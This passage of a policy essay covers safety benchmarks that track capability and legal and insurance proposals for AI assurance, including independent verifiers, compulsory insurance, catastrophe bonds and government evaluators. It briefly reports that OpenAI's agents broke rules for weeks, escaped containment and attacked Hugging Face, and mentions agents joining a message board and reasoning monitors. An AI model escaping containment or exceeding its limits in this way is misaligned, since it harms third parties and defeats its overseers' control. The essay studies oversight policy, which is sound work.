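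They then checked whether the models came in the same order on a safety benchmark as on capability. The usual measure is Spearman's correlation,

1 − 6*S* ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *S* adds up the squared differences between each model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the second and third swap places, *S* is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 90%.

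Scores on MT-Bench, which uses AI judges to imitate human preferences between answers, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the correlation was 62.1%. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, MT-Bench measured ability as much as the ability tests did, and Chatbot Arena nearly as much. Scores on both also rose with the computing power used in training, so a developer could improve them by building a bigger model without doing any safety work.

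When a safety benchmark correlates highly with general capability, a better score is weak evidence of extra effort on safety. The benchmark still has some value, because a model that understands its instructions will cause fewer accidents. However, a more capable model could also do more damage if misused. The exact figures may be different for today's models, but buyers should still ask whether a higher score reflects better safeguards or just a stronger model.

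### What would settle the question?

A developer could test overlap against separation by training several copies of one model with different amounts of work on everyday reliability, then putting all the copies through severe scenarios that the trainers had never seen. The copies with the most reliability training should do the least damage if overlap is right, and about as much as the others if separation is right. For the reason Ren and colleagues give, the developer would also need to check that the training had not made some copies more capable.

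That experiment would not measure the effects on warnings and deployment, which depend on what developers and governments do next. Records of incidents and near-misses over several years would be better evidence. They would support the view that commercial safety work does harm if small failures became rarer, developers gave their agents more freedom, governments dropped plans for stricter rules, and the remaining incidents became more damaging. If near-misses also became rarer and milder while use kept growing, that would support the view that reliability work reduces severe risks too. Outsiders would need to see incidents inside research systems as well as in products, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been breaking OpenAI's rules for weeks before anyone outside knew.

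For now, the evidence for overlap is best for measures that stop agents from acting outside their limits:

| Measure | Evidence on severe risks | How strong is the case for carry-over? |
|---|---|---|
| Containing agents, in research as well as in products | Failed containment let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face | Strong for escapes, absent for misuse by customers |
| Clear limits in an agent's instructions, and automatic review of its actions | Large effects in OpenAI's early experiments | Moderate |
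| Monitoring written reasoning | Would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach, according to OpenAI | Moderate, and may weaken as models write down less |
| Training on reasons and principles | Better behaviour in unfamiliar tests and separate audits | Moderate |
| Training against several benchmarks at once | Carried over to new tests for ten known problems | Moderate for known problems, unknown for others |
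| Protecting models from theft | Weil's argument, which the July breach did not test | Plausible |
| Training on cases like the test | Better test results, but no improvement in separate audits | Weak |
| Making answers more helpful | Ratings mostly follow general ability | Weak |
| Making agents more persistent | Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board | May increase the risk |

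## How could assurance be made to cover severe risks?

Customers will rarely pay for safeguards against weapons or for tests of models they will never use, so someone else has to demand them. In December 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would each hire an external safety auditor by the end of the month. The promise is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

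Lawyers, economists and members of Congress have proposed stronger arrangements, and a law could combine several of them:

| Proposal | Who checks | Who pays for the check | Who loses if the check is wrong | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers | A firm that the developer usually picks | The developer | The victims; the verifier may lose its licence | Compensation, unless victims can sue the developer |
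| Broad compulsory insurance | Liability insurers | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, up to the policy limit | Losses above the limit |
| Compulsory catastrophe insurance | A mutual that the developers own | The developers | Every member of the mutual | Routine losses, and losses beyond the mutual's funds |
| Pooled liability | Developers, by watching one another | The developers | Every developer | Losses beyond what the industry can pay |
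| Catastrophe bonds | Whoever assesses the risk for investors | The insurer or developer that issues the bond | Investors, up to the value of the bond | Most of a very large loss |
| Federal backstop | Whoever the government requires | The developer or the government | Taxpayers | Harm that money can't repair |
| Government evaluators | Public officials | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The victims; the agency risks its reputation | Compensation, unless the law adds liability |

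### Verifiers with a government licence

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that governments set safety goals for AI and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licences of those that failed to achieve the goals. Supporters argue that officials know less about AI than developers do, and that detailed rules soon go out of date.

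Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a developer certified by a private body would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

Recent bills call such a body an independent verification organisation (IVO). Weil describes what states have done with the idea. California's SB 813, which failed, would have shielded developers from liability if they met the standards of a body accredited by the attorney general. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

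The main federal bill has changed since July, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it. The July version, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), set its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The largest developers, which the website PolicyRisk describes as those with more than $5 billion in revenue, would have had to hire an IVO. The bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), each violation of the transparency and reporting rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

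Under the July bill, the IVO would have judged whether a developer's own safety framework, if followed, was adequate. The bill did not list tests that the developer must pass. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports this approach because it can adapt as AI and the best safety practices change. But it also leaves the IVO to decide what "adequate" means.

Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on November 19, with the full text to follow. According to BillTrack50, the July version would have overridden some state laws on auditing and reporting. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the revision would leave stronger state laws in place. It still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, a Republican, had not formally joined the revised bill by early December.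 Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs, but would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their IVO, the arrangement that made other certifiers lenient. The market would also be so small that an IVO with two of the five or six frontier developers as clients could lose half its income by giving one of them an unfavorable report. The supply of good verifiers is uncertain too. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms offer AI assurance in the UK alone, few if any of them certified by the national accreditation service.

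Fathom, the non-profit that turned Ball's idea into model legislation, replies that the FRONTIER Act holds developers and IVOs to one public standard and lets the government revoke an IVO's licence if its work proves inadequate. That threat works best against failures that happen often. Suppose a lenient IVO lets each of five developers run a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every year, and a strict one would halve that risk. After ten years, the lenient IVO would still have a 95% chance of a clean record, compared with about 98% for the strict one. The government couldn't tell them apart by their results, so it would have to examine how they work. Weil answers that if the government had an agency capable of that, it would have much less reason to use IVOs.

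This is probably too pessimistic. Repeating a sample of an IVO's tests takes fewer experts than running them all, and repeat tests were among the reforms that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. The agency could also assign IVOs to developers and pay the IVOs from a levy on the industry. Congress could add both changes to the FRONTIER Act without abandoning private verifiers.

A liability shield also weakens developers' incentive to adopt safeguards that the IVO's standard omits. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but the standard doesn't mention it. A developer that victims can sue has a reason to buy the safeguard. A developer with a shield can ignore it, because meeting the standard already protects the developer in court. Defenders of a shield could reply that lawsuits do little to prevent the largest catastrophes, which no developer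 could pay for. That supports having a standard, but not removing liability for harms that a developer could pay for. Connecticut's version keeps more of that liability than SB 813 would have.

### Insurance that developers must buy

Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and leave the checking to insurers. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and make sure insurers could pay. Insurers would assess what a model can do, how it performs in safety tests and how the developer plans to release it. They could refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed a problem. A new frontier training run, or a decision to publish a model's weights, would trigger a fresh assessment. Weil would also make insurers publish their assessments and hold them liable for false ones, because once a catastrophe far exceeds what an insurer can pay, the insurer has little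 more to lose.

Trout wants a narrower requirement that covers only catastrophic risks. Customers already push developers to prevent many ordinary failures, so insuring those could add moral hazard and correct little. Under Trout's plan, one specialised insurer would cover the few major developers, who would ideally own it together as a mutual. It could not lose business to a more lenient competitor. Trout would also bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they cover. A developer with a captive would still be risking only its own money, and no outsider would have a financial reason to inspect the developer.

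A mutual has a conflict of interest too, since the companies it inspects would control it. Each member would want the others to be careful, because it would help pay for their accidents. But the members might all prefer to ignore a danger they shared, such as releasing new models too quickly. They would also have to show their most valuable secrets to a body that their competitors partly owned. The American utilities that formed the nuclear mutual had less to hide from one another, because they mostly served separate areas.

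Some of the best evidence that compulsory cover changes behaviour comes from oil and gas producers in Texas. A small producer could take the profits from a well, go bankrupt and leave the state to plug it. From late 2001 Texas required producers to post a bond towards the cost of plugging their wells. The bond was typically between $25,000 and $250,000, depending on how many wells a producer had. Many producers had previously paid a small yearly fee instead.

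The economist Judson Boomhower studied the change in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). The rule reached each producer when its yearly licence came up for renewal, so Boomhower could tell whether producers left the industry because of the rule or for other reasons, such as a change in oil prices. Boomhower also compared small producers with large ones, which the rule affected less because they could already pay for most of the damage they did. About 6% of producers left as the rule took effect. Most were small and had poor environmental records, and larger companies took over much of their production. Producers abandoned about 70% fewer wells each year, and violations of water protection rules fell by about 25%.

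This is much stronger evidence than the records of boiler or cyber insurers, because the rule applied to careful and careless producers alike. But part of the improvement came from bad producers leaving, and Texas had plenty of others to take over their wells. The bonds could also cover a useful share of the likely damage. A company that sells such a bond can demand repayment from the producer, so the producer has less reason to become careless than it would with insurance. The study supports Trout and Weil's claim that a mandate can reduce harm, but it is weaker evidence that an insurer could make one of six giant AI developers safer.

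### Can insurers judge the risk?

In their article on what cyber insurance can teach us about AI, Schwarcz and Wolff argue that making developers liable for any harm their systems cause may not be the best way to promote safety. Liable developers will buy insurance, and their insurers will have to judge risks they can't measure. Cyber insurers in that position competed for customers and learned little about which precautions worked. Insurance might therefore make it cheaper for AI developers to pay for harm without giving them more reason to prevent it.

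California has moved away from liability. In 2024 its governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made some developers liable for harm from their models. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note that the new law focuses less on liability and limits fines to $1 million.

Insurers are poorly placed to price AI risks accurately. CSIS reports that generative AI fails three of the nine criteria that insurers commonly use to decide whether they can insure a risk, and meets five more only with difficulty. The worst problem is that insurers can't see which models their customers run, what the customers use them for or whether their safeguards exist. This should be easier to fix for six developers than for thousands of businesses, since an insurer could send specialists to each developer.

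Even with good access, insurers' estimates of the risk could vary enormously. Suppose a developer needs $20 billion of cover against a catastrophe. An insurer that puts the yearly chance at 0.01% would expect claims to average $2 million a year, and one that puts it at 1% would expect $200 million. If they compete, the insurer with the lower estimate will win the contract. Even if the true chance is 1%, that insurer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim.

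Weil replies that insurers have never waited for a long record of losses. They covered satellite launches before satellites had any loss history, and they need only a price at which they are willing to provide cover. They would charge developers more if their systems were hard to assess, which would reward openness. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, also predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and point out that cyber insurance started small too.

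Those replies show that insurers could probably sell the cover, but not that it would make developers more careful. Trout's plan answers Schwarcz and Wolff better than Weil's does, because a single mutual would have no rival to undercut it and could refuse to insure a developer that did not fix a serious weakness. The mutual could still be wrong about the risk, but competition would not push it to choose the lowest estimate.

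Both plans also depend on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance alone will not make companies pay for the harm they cause others. If victims can't win in court, a liability insurer has no claims to prevent. Victims may struggle to prove that an AI system was defective when nobody can see how it reached a decision, so many scholars favour strict liability, which doesn't require victims to prove fault. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, thinks the usual argument for strict liability is biased because it leaves out some of the effects of expanding liability.

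### When the damage exceeds the insurance

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could just about handle an AI catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger ones, they sketch a tower of cover, in which each layer pays only after the one below it has run out. In an example with invented amounts, a mutual, with help from other insurers and investors, pays the first $20 billion. The responsible developer pays the next $50 billion, the most a court could collect from it. Five other developers then pay up to $10 billion each, and the government pays the rest.

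| Damage | Mutual and its backers | Responsible developer | Other developers | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $15 billion | Nothing more | Nothing more | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion | $30 billion | Nothing |
| $10 trillion | $20 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $9.88 trillion |

The scenario in the last row is plausible. Trout and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 caused more than $10 trillion in health-related losses in the United States, and an AI-assisted biological attack could be as costly. In the example, the mutual and the developers would pay 1.2% of the damage. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so it would have to borrow enormous sums or leave victims with much of the loss.

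Pooled liability, the layer that falls on the other developers, is based on the nuclear industry's shared assessments. It gives each developer a reason to care about its rivals' precautions. The responsible developer should pay first, because otherwise the most careful company would owe as much as the most careless. But the money could be hard to collect, because every developer's share price might fall just when payment was due.

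A catastrophe bond avoids that problem because investors pay in advance. They might put $1 billion into a trust and earn 5 percentage points a year more than on a safe bond. If a catastrophe meets the bond's terms, the insurer takes the money. Otherwise, the investors get it back. Investors who thought the chance was 2% a year would expect to lose 2 of those 5 points on average and keep 3 as a reward for taking the risk. Some researchers therefore hope the bond's price would show how dangerous well-informed investors think AI is.

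Trout and colleagues argue that catastrophe bonds would still require somebody to do the expensive assessment that an insurer needs, because developers know far more about the risks than investors do. The bonds are also expensive because investors must set aside the full amount of the cover. They make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.

A federal backstop would help keep insurers in the market. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers then withdrew and businesses stopped using AI. The government would probably have to help after such a disaster anyway. By promising that help in advance, it could ask developers for better security, more openness or a yearly premium in return. If it asks for too little, the backstop can encourage carelessness, and Trout and colleagues cite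 evidence of moral hazard under the American terrorism insurance programme.

None of this gives a developer much reason to prevent the part of a catastrophe that the industry could never pay for. Weil would have courts charge for that part after near misses, through punitive damages. A rough version of the sum is

damages for each near miss = yearly chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe ÷ yearly chance of a near miss

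Suppose a developer's careless containment carries a 0.01% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. If the same carelessness also carries a 2% yearly chance of a near miss, a court would have to award $5 billion per near miss to make expected damages equal that harm. A large developer could pay that, and would then have a reason to spend up to $100 million a year on better containment.

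OpenAI's agents' attack on Hugging Face might have been a suitable case. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had never happened. If it settled on 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the award would fall to $500 million. Scholars also disagree about punitive damages in general. Trout and colleagues note that limiting them would make liability easier to insure.

### Deliberate misuse

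Insurance is least suited to the risk that a customer uses a model to build a weapon. Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse, as they have with hacking, and say that insurance cannot replace law enforcement. A court might not hold the developer responsible for a customer's crime, in which case the developer's liability insurer would have little reason to check its safeguards. Ball's proposal would deliberately remove that liability for certified developers.

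Ball could reply that the private body would check those safeguards before issuing a certificate. An IVO can test whether a model helps users make a dangerous virus without waiting for an attack or knowing who would pay for the damage. Verification therefore suits misuse better than insurance does, provided the verifier is strict.

A private verifier may also lack the knowledge to run the most important tests, because governments keep much of what they know about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons secret. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments run classified tests themselves and give insurers a summary score, which no private evaluator could produce. The score would also be useful to an IVO.

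### Why some checks may have to be public

Liability is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe if nobody could pay for the damage. Officials could instead examine a model first and stop the developer if it is too dangerous. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would take this approach. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast a developer's AI capabilities grew.

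The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That seems to cover an escape like the one that harmed Hugging Face, but it may not cover misuse, where the model does what its user intended.

The usual objection that the government lacks the expertise is less convincing for frontier AI development than for an industry with thousands of companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that, with roughly five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private assessment industry that does not exist yet. If the five developers released 30 models a year in total, and each model took ten people six weeks to assess, the work would need about 40 full-time evaluators. Testing unreleased models as well might take several times as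 many, but still far fewer than many regulators employ.

Hiring them would be harder than it looks from the number, because developers can pay much more. The institute warns that a requirement for government approval would be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Otherwise the Center would have to delay models or approve them without examining them properly.

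Public evaluators would not bear the losses from their mistakes either, and politicians might press them to approve a model quickly. But their income would not depend on pleasing a developer, and a developer could not replace them with someone more lenient. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports, asked Senate leaders for something between the two approaches. They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits, but did not insist that public officials carry out the audits.

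Insurers could therefore cover accidents they can pay for, IVOs could carry out routine tests, and officials could repeat some of those tests and run the classified ones. Only the officials would need the power to stop a release. Under the SAFE AI Act, emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months.
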